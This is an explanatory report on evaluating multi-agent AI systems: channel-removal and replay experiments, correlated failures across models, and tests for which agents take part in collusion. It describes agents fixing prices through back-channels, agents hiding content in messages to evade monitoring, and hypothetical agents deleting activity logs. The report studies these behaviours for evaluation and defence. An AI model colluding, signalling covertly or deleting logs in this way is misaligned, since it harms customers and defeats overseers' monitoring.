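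Sävje proves that the usual estimates still approach the expected exposure effect as the number of units grows, even if the mapping makes large errors, provided the errors of different units are only weakly related. Researchers generally cannot test this condition. A forgotten package server would seriously threaten it, because the mapping could make the same error for every agent that uses the server. Evaluators who can reset their agents and run them again can make the estimate more precise by adding runs, because errors in separate runs are unrelated. The average being estimated would still include the forgotten route.

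*Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) proposes tests of whether a mapping is correct, and *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (2026) proposes a way to learn the mapping from data. Such a test can give good grounds for rejecting a mapping, but a mapping that passes may still be missing a route.

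Researchers have only begun to apply this approach to AI agents. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) addresses interference in populations that mix people and AI. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran 448 trials, with an analysis plan fixed in advance, on a simulated social platform where agents vote on one another's posts. The agents' wording became more alike when they saw a feed ranked by their peers' votes. When the amount of exposure was matched, spreading it over several sources had no reliable advantage.

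One of Usman and Williamson's comparisons added other agents' posts and the ranking at the same time, so, as they acknowledge, it does not isolate the effect of the ranking.

### Anthropic's bug search

A similar problem affects a more striking result, which Anthropic reported in August 2026. In the experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which reported bugs were new and valid. Anthropic compared this group with agents that worked alone, each searching an assigned part of the code. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview.

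| | Sharing a forum | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per bug | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |
| Bugs the other method missed | 254 | 9 |

The group found almost 13 times as many bugs as the independent agents, but it used about four times as many tokens, so it found roughly three times as many bugs per token. Much of the remaining difference comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to concentrate on each project's core directories, while the group could search anywhere and found about half of its bugs outside those directories.

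Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per bug within the core directories. A rough calculation still puts the group slightly ahead. Half of the group's 266 bugs is 133, which works out to about 203,000 tokens per bug, even counting all the tokens the group spent elsewhere. But the independent agents found only 21 bugs, too few to draw a strong conclusion from that gap.

Only 12 bugs appeared in both sets of results. This suggests the methods are complementary, as Anthropic says, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the forum, because the agents were searching different places. The group's agents also built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of bugs. They might have done some of this without a forum, since they had more freedom and a longer run.

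A relation-removal test would switch off the forum but keep the same 45 agents, prompt, projects and token budget. Anthropic did not report this comparison, so the experiment does not show how many of the 266 bugs depended on contact between agents.

Even if an evaluation finds no effect, that result might not apply to real attacks. The Cooperative AI Foundation reads Anthropic's results as showing similar numbers of bugs after accounting for token use. It argues that bug searches may understate the value of coordination, because an agent working alone can find a flaw that lies entirely in its part of the code. An attacker may need to combine several flaws or act in many places before the defenders respond.

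### When either channel is enough

Relation removal can also miss a connection. Suppose agent B can pass a harmful instruction to agent C by message or through a shared file, and either route is enough to make C fail. If the evaluator removes only one route, the instruction still reaches C through the other. Each route then appears to have no effect, although B caused C's failure.

Anthropic's pricing agents continued to match prices through a public listings board after losing their direct channels. An evaluator who cut only those channels might have concluded that communication did not affect the prices.

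The best reply is to cut the channels both one at a time and together. The table uses invented failure rates for C to compare this case with one in which C needs half of the instruction from each channel.

| Channels open | Either channel is enough | Both channels are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Message and file | 80% | 80% |
| Message only | 80% | 10% |
| File only | 80% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

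When either channel alone is enough to cause the failures, cutting one has no effect and cutting both lowers the failure rate by 70 points. When both channels are necessary, cutting either one lowers the rate by 70 points, so adding the two effects would give 140 points, twice the actual effect of cutting both.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the total fairly. The evaluator removes the channels in every possible order and averages the change from removing each one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a Shapley estimator to attribute failures to steps in an agent's run, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes using Shapley values to detect events that duplicate or depend on each other. In the left-hand case, the channel removed first contributes nothing and the one removed second contributes 70 points, so each receives 35. Each channel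 also receives 35 points in the right-hand case, so the shares cannot distinguish a spare route from an essential one. The evaluator should therefore publish the four failure rates as well.

Testing every combination of ties soon becomes impractical, since six participants can have 30 directed ties and therefore over a billion combinations. A faster procedure is to run the full system, cut each tie in turn, then cut all of them and restore each in turn. Cutting single ties finds those that are necessary, and restoring single ties finds those that are enough on their own. For 30 ties this takes 62 sets of runs. The procedure can still miss ties that matter. For example, if C needs any two of three channels, neither cutting one nor restoring one has any effect.

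These procedures cannot remove a channel that the evaluator does not know about. If C also has a saved copy of B's file, cutting the messages and the file will make it look as though B had no effect. Evaluators still need to list the channels carefully before any causal test.

### When cutting a tie changes the task

Removing a tie may change how agents behave as well as stop influence between them. An agent that usually waits for a colleague's reply may spend the whole run waiting, or an error message may prompt it to look for another route. If the team then leaks fewer records, this could be because no planted instruction spread or because the team got no work done. Measuring how much ordinary work the agents complete helps to distinguish these explanations.

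Replay narrows the comparison to a single message. The evaluator records a run, restores the system to the moment before a message, changes or deletes that message, and lets the run continue. The two runs are identical up to that message. For example, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a method called C3 that keeps the history fixed, samples alternative messages from one agent, and compares what follows.

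The outcome could still change by chance, so the evaluator must also rerun the original version. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if at least one of several proposed corrections turns the failure into a success. Suppose a failed run would succeed 20% of the time if repeated unchanged. With five corrections to an irrelevant step, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, so the step would usually look responsible. When Paliskara and colleagues tried to repair failed group food orders, they also reran the scenarios unchanged as a control. Stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more orders than the reruns did.

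Evaluators must also decide what to hold fixed after the change. *EDGE* (2026) repairs an early error and reruns the agents' reasoning, but keeps every tool result from the original run. This gives a clean estimate of how one error affects another through the agents' reasoning, but misses influence through the environment. If B's message leads C to delete a file, and the evaluator removes the message, a later agent that looks for the file will still receive the old "file not found" result. *MACIE* (2025) instead overrides one agent's actions and lets the other agents and the environment respond. This includes the indirect routes, but the responses come from a learned model of the system, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on that model. *Causal Agent Replay* reruns steps with the agent's own policy, but its validation so far uses synthetic cases with known answers.

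Deleting a message also leaves the receiving agent without a reply, which could itself change what the agent does. To avoid this side effect, the evaluator can replace the message with a placebo that has a similar length, sender and time but lacks the content under test. Any change is then more likely to come from the content. In Doug and Mira's case, an evaluator could replace Doug's warning with an unrelated remark and see whether Mira still decided to stop complying.

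*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar control. It replays an agent with its original input, with a sham edit, and without the earlier content that seemed to support a particular point in its output. The point appeared with an average probability of 0.958 in the original replays, 0.960 after the sham edits, and 0.021 after the removal. Editing alone had almost no effect, so the missing content accounts for almost all of the drop.

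The method also checks whether a point was the agent's own by removing everything earlier agents contributed, leaving only the task and the agent's role. If the point still appears at least two thirds of the time, the method confirms it as new. An evaluator could use the same check on a harmful action, since an action that still appears is probably inherited.

These figures are unusually clean, partly because the test checks whether an idea passed from one text to another, which is easier to determine than whether a message led to a data leak several steps later. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated the replays, edited the text and judged the results, so its mistakes at one stage may have gone unnoticed at the next.

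A neutral placebo can also be hard to find. "No update" may reassure an agent that was about to raise an alarm, and an irrelevant message may make it suspicious. Trying several placebos helps, because an effect that appears with only one of them probably comes from its wording. If the evaluator suspects collusion, the timing of a message may also be a signal, so a placebo sent at the same moment could preserve the influence they want to remove.

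## Agents that behave alike without contact

Some agents fail together even though they have no connection that an evaluator could remove. In the earlier example, agents A and E, which share a model and prompt but no channel, both deleted their activity logs on the same afternoon. Suppose a badly worded line in the prompt caused both deletions. Then neither agent affected the other, but the company still lost two sets of logs.

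### Is a shared failure an interaction?

The case for counting A and E as connected is that joint harm matters whatever its cause. Safety estimates often assume that agents fail independently, but a company that has one agent check another's work gets little protection if both tend to make the same mistakes.

Agents can fail in the same way without communicating, a problem the Gradient Institute calls "monoculture collapse". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate it with five fraud-detection agents fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors as they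 communicate. Monoculture collapse comes from how developers specified the system, so it can happen before any agent sends a message. The risk is highest when all the agents share a base model, but it can remain when they use different models, because those may have similar architectures, training data and training methods.

Sensible individual choices can produce a monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising this idea. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would.

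The argument against counting A and E as interacting is that no output of A affects E, so separating them cannot prevent the deletions. The company needs to correct the prompt instead. If a report calls the deletions an interaction, investigators may look for a message that never existed, or the company may pay for isolation that changes nothing.

Agents A and E do not interact, since neither affects the other. But any estimate of how often both will fail should account for their resemblance.

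### The common-cause calculation

Reliability engineers deal with the same problem in backup equipment. Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of tasks (1% × 1%).

Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of tasks, and a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared source that makes both fail on 0.1% of tasks. Each agent also fails independently on 0.9% of tasks, and these failures coincide on 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0081% of tasks. Both agents therefore fail on about 0.11% of tasks, 11 times the 0.01% expected if all their failures were independent. Engineers call the shared fraction, here one tenth, the beta factor.

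| Share of failures from the shared source | Two agents both fail | Three agents all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

The last column assumes that the source affects all three agents. Adding a third agent makes total failure a hundred times rarer if the agents fail independently, but only slightly rarer if a tenth of their failures are shared.

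An evaluator can estimate how often two copies of a model with no contact will both fail by testing a single copy, squaring its failure rate in each scenario, and averaging the results. Suppose the model fails 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never fails in the others, so its overall failure rate is 1%. In the difficult scenario, both copies fail 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Averaged over all ten scenarios, that is 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% that comes from squaring the overall failure rate.

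In this example, an evaluator who repeats only the difficult scenario will find that the copies fail independently. The evaluator has to compare results across scenarios to see the copies' shared weakness.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found this pattern in about 2.5 million answers from 15 models, which estimated quantities in 529 questions without communicating. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With the question held fixed, the correlation was about zero. Teams of copies also did almost exactly as well as artificial teams that the researchers assembled from separate answers to each question. This is good evidence that testing copies separately is enough when they have no contact, at least for questions of this kind.

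### How often different models make the same mistakes

The company could give E a model from another developer, but the two models might still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

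Sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on their errors by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with that information for all models. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors more often than two average models do, by about 13.5 points on Helm and 5 points on Hugging Face.

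Models from different developers can also closely resemble each other. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interview, even though no firm influenced another. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Part of this gap would remain even if every firm were accurate, because they would all reject the same unsuitable people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical assessment, expresses doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk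 of such exclusion.

Several later studies convert correlation into an effective number of independent agents. For *n* agents whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) apply this idea to panels of models that judge other models' answers.

| Group | Average correlation | Equivalent independent agents |
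|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model, estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 different models, estimating quantities (projected) | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Ten judges | About 0.21 | 3.51 |

In the nine-judge study, all the judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one.

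Mixing models still helps somewhat. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests calculation, found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results, so their failures overlapped only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a majority vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But a vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

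Later evidence suggests that whether two models come from the same developer is a poor guide to whether they behave independently. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish pairs of models from the same family from other pairs. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

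Faulty answer keys may explain some of these shared errors, because several accurate models can give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, removing suspect questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause there. A more serious limitation is that most of these studies use questions with known answers, and two models that miss the same exam question may not leak the same file when they act as agents.

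### Statistical definitions of connection

Some definitions use only the agents' recorded behaviour. Mutual information measures how much knowing one agent's behaviour reduces uncertainty about another's. For behaviours *X* and *Y*, it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Suppose A and E each delete their logs on half of all days. The mutual information between their choices is zero if they choose days independently and one bit if they always choose the same days. It is one bit whether A instructs E or both follow a shared schedule.

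Mutual information is also a poor indicator of shared failures when failures are rare. For the two agents that fail on 1% of tasks and share a tenth of their failures, it is only 0.0024 bits, compared with 0.081 if they always failed together. Yet they fail together 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Transfer entropy is a directional measure of how much A's past behaviour improves a prediction of E's next action, beyond what E's own past already provides. A high value does not establish that A influences E. Suppose both agents buy or sell according to a news feed as unpredictable as a coin toss, and A receives each item one step before E. A's last action then predicts E's next one perfectly, while E's own past does not help. The transfer entropy is one bit from A to E and zero from E to A, so A seems to direct E, although removing A would not change what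 E does.

Partial information decomposition examines what two agents' behaviour reveals about a third quantity, such as the group's performance. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that the method divides this information into four parts: what only the first agent provides, what only the second provides, what either provides alone (redundancy), and what appears only when both are known (synergy). The data give only three equations for these four parts, so researchers need an additional rule. One option is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts the two agents provide individually, but other rules can give different results.

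Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. This makes the method better than mutual information at distinguishing copies from agents with complementary roles. But synergy does not prove contact either. Suppose two unconnected agents each log in at random half the time, and an alarm sounds when exactly one is logged in. Neither agent's status alone helps predict the alarm, but the two together determine it. All the information is synergistic because of how the alarm works, even though the agents have no effect on each other.

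### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this method to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent chose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not know the size of the group or the others' guesses. If they all adjusted the same way, the total could swing back and forth past the target, so they did better by adjusting differently.

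The agents exchanged no messages, but the feedback depended on every agent's guess, so it was a channel between them. The game therefore tests coordination through shared feedback and cannot show what agents like A and E would do.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules of the game. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as an engineer with particular interests. In the third, each agent received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

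One test measured synergy between pairs of agents, meaning how much their current guesses jointly predicted their next ones. A second checked whether the group's current error predicted its next error better than the agents' separate guesses did. A third measured how well sets of three agents predicted the group's next error. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removed any lasting roles. Another shifted the agents' histories in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but disrupted its alignment with the others. Riedl also compared the results with those from simulated agents that followed a fixed halving strategy and did not coordinate.

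About 32% of individual groups showed significant pairwise synergy. Only about 3.5% passed the group-error test at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, although the combined result for all groups was highly significant. Sets of three agents predicted the group's next error only when agents were told to think about others. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

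The choice of control could reverse the findings. The table gives *p*-values for pairwise synergy when Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two. A low value means the synergy would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Condition | Time trends removed | Fixed halving strategy removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

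Riedl considers the halving-strategy control stricter because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback independently. He attributes the 0.991 to the test's low power with sparse data. That is reasonable, but the finding still depends on an assumption about how uncoordinated agents behave. The 0.025 is also only modest evidence in a study with so many tests. Riedl claims nothing about causal direction beyond the order of events.

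### Why observation cannot separate influence from similarity

The economist Charles Manski called one version of this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who doesn't know how mirrors work and sees a person and their reflection move together cannot tell which causes the other to move. Similarly, someone who sees only that an agent behaves like its group cannot tell whether the group influences the agent or all the members face the same pressures.

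Suppose each agent's rate of risky actions, *r*, depends on the pressure in a shared prompt, *x*, and on the group's average rate, *r̄*:

*r* = *cx* + *b* *r̄*

If the agents are alike, *r* equals *r̄*, so *r* = *cx* / (1 − *b*). The rate is then 0.2*x* both with *c* = 0.2 and no influence (*b* = 0) and with *c* = 0.1 and strong influence (*b* = 0.5). No amount of data on *r* and *x* can distinguish the two cases, but cutting the ties would leave the rate unchanged in the first and halve it in the second.

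Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that records of individual ties are not enough to tell influence from similarity. If people become friends because they share a trait that the researcher cannot see, a friend's past behaviour is evidence of the trait in both of them. It therefore helps predict what the other person will do next, even if neither influences the other. Similarly, if a company puts its most cautious agents in one chat channel, their messages could seem to spread caution that the agents all had before they joined.

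The direction of a tie doesn't establish whether influence passed along it. Some researchers had argued that influence must be present if people resemble the friends they name more than those friends resemble them. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people 5,000 times, with no influence between them. The estimated effects still differed in the direction that suggests influence in about 77% of the simulations.

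Observation can be enough if the researcher measures every trait that affects both the ties and the behaviour, or makes strong assumptions about how they are related. Measuring these traits is more realistic for AI agents than for people, because an operator can record each agent's model version, prompt and tools. But the Google and Writer models show that important similarities may be invisible from outside. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people often share an environment. Similarly, a tool failure could affect every agent on a team at once.

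Experiments can separate the explanations. As in the tests for interference, the evaluator can deliberately make only A fail and see whether E's failure rate changes. The evaluator can also vary both contact and whether the agents share a model, to measure the effects together. The table gives invented rates at which two agents both fail, when each agent alone fails 10% of the time.

| | No channel | Channel open |
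|---|---|---|
| Different models | 1% | 4% |
| Same model | 6% | 9% |

Here the shared model adds 5 percentage points and the channel adds 3. The evaluator should also report each agent's own failure rate, because a replacement model might be more or less reliable overall. Where possible, the evaluator should assign models and channels at random, so that cautious agents don't all have the same contacts.

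Fortuna and Bertalanič used a similar design in which models debated each other. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error shared by all copies of a model. Models that revised their answers alone improved as much as those that debated. Most of the agents' error was present before they communicated.

Agents can also act alike because each expects the other to do so. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) separates this from ordinary similarity by changing the rewards in a coordination game. Language models made more similar choices than people did even without an incentive to match. They were much better than people at matching when that was the goal, and much worse at making different choices from each other. An evaluator could remove any mention of another agent from the prompt and see whether the matching continues. If it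 does, expectations about the other agent are probably not the cause.

### Recording similarity as a second kind of tie

An evaluator can keep A and E in the same report by recording similarity separately from channels. The similarity record shows where backups are less independent than they seem. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system of 21 agents that build investment portfolios, warns that a shared language model could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". An evaluator who had recorded the shared model would know to give all 21 agents the same misleading input and count how many fail.

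The main drawback of similarity ties is that they can easily overwhelm the graph. Linking every pair of 1,000 agents that share a model would add 499,500 ties, so the evaluator should draw the model as a separate node, like the shared allowance. The evaluator must also exclude similarity ties from any search for routes between agents. If E later gained a channel to F, A would still be unable to reach F, however closely A resembled E.

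The evaluator must also decide what counts as similar. Grouping agents by shared model or prompt is easy, but it misses unrelated models with the same weaknesses. Measuring similarity is more informative but takes more work. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much shared structure a compression program found in their answers to open-ended questions. They then measured shared errors on ten other benchmarks with a score where zero means chance agreement. The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar text. Text similarity can therefore help an evaluator choose which models to combine, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors on average than expected by chance.

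A measured similarity tie also depends on the tasks used and can become outdated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a developer updates a model. An evaluator should therefore report the tasks, the date and the joint failure rate with each tie. For A and E, the entry might list a shared model and prompt, no channel between them, and 100 failures each on the same 10,000 tasks. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on one task. If they failed together on 11, the company would know not to rely on E as a backup for A, but it would have no reason to conclude that the agents had coordinated.

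## Which agents are parties to collusion

Agents that communicate may not be colluding. Two agents that exchange delivery dates are connected, and so are two agents that plan to overcharge a customer, but only the second pair is colluding. An evaluator therefore has to find out what the agents are coordinating to do and which of them are taking part. If ten agents share a chat channel and two of them plan a fraud there, all ten are in one connected group, but the other eight may be bystanders.

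The table gives a workable version of four criteria for membership.

| Criterion | An agent is a party if | Agents it catches | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages about a plan | It proposes a plan that breaks the rules, or accepts one | Those that discuss the plan, even if they never act on it | Those that coordinate silently or hide their messages |
| Conduct | It rewards cooperation and punishes deviation, so that deviating does not pay | Those that enforce the arrangement, whether or not they agreed to it | Those that go along with it but never punish anyone |
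| Joint gain | It does better than it would if all acted independently, at the expense of people the rules protect | Everyone who profits, including bystanders | Members of plots that fail |
| Joint capability | Its permissions combine with another agent's in a way that company policy should prevent | Those that could collude, even if they never have | Those that collude using only ordinary permissions |

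### What agents write to each other

Open messages can be clear evidence of a plan. In the first round of Anthropic's pricing game, one agent wrote that a price war would hurt everyone's margin and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, agents with a private back-channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about simulated auctions with a chat channel, describes agents that negotiated price floors and took turns at the profitable trades. In those auctions, 75% of Grok 4's games and 32% of Claude Sonnet 4's had an "illegality score" of 7 or more. Both are older models, so these shares may not hold for current ones.

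Agents may also propose a plan and not carry it out. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, let small language models send one message per period in a simulated trading market. About 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but no agent threatened to punish anyone, and none responded when the researchers made another agent deviate. An evaluator who counted only messages would have reported widespread collusion, even though the messages had no effect on the market.

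Messages can also carry hidden content, which Motwani and colleagues studied in 2024. Reid and colleagues list this kind of covert coordination among the ways agents could evade monitoring. Evaluators therefore cannot identify the parties from a message log alone. An agent may be taking part even if all its messages look harmless, and another agent may forward one of those messages without detecting the hidden content.

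### Agreement and parallel conduct

Competition lawyers have long had to decide when sellers with the same high price are acting together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two petrol station managers who agree by phone to raise their prices have broken it. But if each manager watches the other's sign and decides that undercutting would only start a price war, they may charge the same high price without any agreement. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is generally lawful.

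This distinction fits AI agents badly. Joseph Harrington, an economist, argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that programs which choose their own pricing rules without human intervention do not violate Section 1 when they collude, and he proposes a way to make such collusion unlawful. Customers pay the same high price in either case, so the legal difference depends on how the sellers arrived at it.

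Courts look for communication partly because they cannot observe a manager's strategy. An evaluator can probe an AI agent's strategy by replaying its run with something changed and seeing how the agent responds. This makes the conduct criterion practical for AI agents even where nobody could apply it to human managers.

Prices can still provide evidence when sellers may have agreed to use the same software. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* summarises a test that Harrington developed for this. If firms have agreed to adopt a third party's pricing algorithm, the prices it sets should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than non-adopters. The test could support a finding about the adopters as a group, but it does not show what any single pricing agent would do if another cut its price.

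### Forcing one seller to cut its price

A seller that undercuts a cartel gains customers. The high price therefore lasts only if the other sellers respond in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable. Economists test for this by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the others respond.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps a table of how well each one pays in each situation. The programs learned to charge high prices without communicating. Calvano and colleagues concluded that punishment sustained these prices, because a price cut was followed by a limited period of low prices and then a gradual return to cooperation.

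Tran and Yu adapted the test to language models, whose behaviour varies by chance. They copy a running market and force one agent to cut its price in one of the copies. They give both copies the same random draws so that, as far as possible, any difference between them comes from the price cut. They then calculate how far the rival follows the cut.

Response = (rival's price without the cut − rival's price after the cut) / size of the cut

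For example, suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the researchers make one charge 1.63. If the other also drops to 1.63, the response is 0.18 / 0.18 = 1. A response above zero does not by itself show punishment, because a seller that cares only about this period's profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does. In this market, such a seller's response is 0.29 to 0.44. Tran and Yu therefore use the term enforcement only if the response is larger than this and the cut loses money for the seller that made it.

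The test can distinguish between agents that charge almost identical prices. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small language model, each against one of two scripted rivals. One rival always copied the agent's last price, and the other often undercut the agent. After training, Tran and Yu paired each agent with a copy of itself.

| | Trained against the copying rival | Trained against the undercutting rival |
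|---|---|---|
| Profit, compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Response to a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the cut, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The agents in the first pair had learned not to undercut but did not respond when undercut, so neither would be a party under the conduct criterion. The agents in the second pair enforced the high price, though not very firmly, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced a pair that enforced its price at all.

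Even when a program responds to a rival's forced price cut, that response may not be what keeps prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and reproduced the pattern that Calvano and colleagues had found. A one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one seller to *raise* its price, the rival also responded with a lower price in 960 pairs, which would be odd behavior between cartel partners. They also calculated that the best possible deviation, which can last many periods, would raise a program's profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations.

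Tran and Yu, by contrast, study the same kind of market and classify its Q-learning sellers as punishers. Both studies find that a simple price cut loses money, but they differ on whether that is enough to call the sellers punishers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test is better for showing that no seller could profit by leaving the arrangement, while Tran and Yu's simpler test is enough to show that one agent's response makes an ordinary price cut unprofitable.

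Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also re-paired each program with one from a different training run. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The coordination seems to have depended on the original pairing, so calling either program a colluder on its own would be misleading. An evaluator who finds two colluding agents should test each one with other partners before assuming that it would collude elsewhere.

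An unprofitable price cut is also weak evidence of collusion unless prices were high beforehand and another agent responded to the cut. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), about 41% of the cuts tested early in training were unprofitable, although prices were still close to the competitive level. The test can miss collusion too, because an agent that punishes only large or repeated cuts would appear harmless if the evaluator forced one small cut. Evaluators should vary the size and length of the cut, and force price rises as a comparison.

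### Prices in experiments with language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) provided the best-known early evidence that language models can reach prices above the competitive level. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they cooperate or retaliate, and did not tell them that their rival was a computer. With one version of the instructions, profits came close to those of a monopolist controlling both firms. A version that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level.

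Fish and colleagues also looked for the reasons in the plans the agents wrote for themselves. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent's price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. This is good evidence that concern about retaliation affects what an agent charges, but it does not show that the rival would retaliate.

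Fish and colleagues used a regression to show that agents tended to lower their prices after a competitor did. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to consider only the current period. Such an agent has no reason to punish a rival for the sake of later profits, so the regression cannot distinguish a cartel member from a seller that adjusts to its competition.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of sellers, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. The table compares its results with those of the other experiments.

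| Experiment | What the agents could see | Communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, two sellers | All prices, and their own sales and profits | Through prices only | Prices above the competitive level, and near-monopoly profits with one prompt |
| Keppo and colleagues, two to five sellers | Their own results, and rivals' past prices | Through prices only | Prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five |
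| Anthropic, three to eight sellers | A public listings board | Private back-channel in some runs | Agreed minimum prices with the channel, and identical prices without it |
| Tran and Yu, two GPT-5.2 sellers | As in Fish and colleagues | Through prices only | Cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions |

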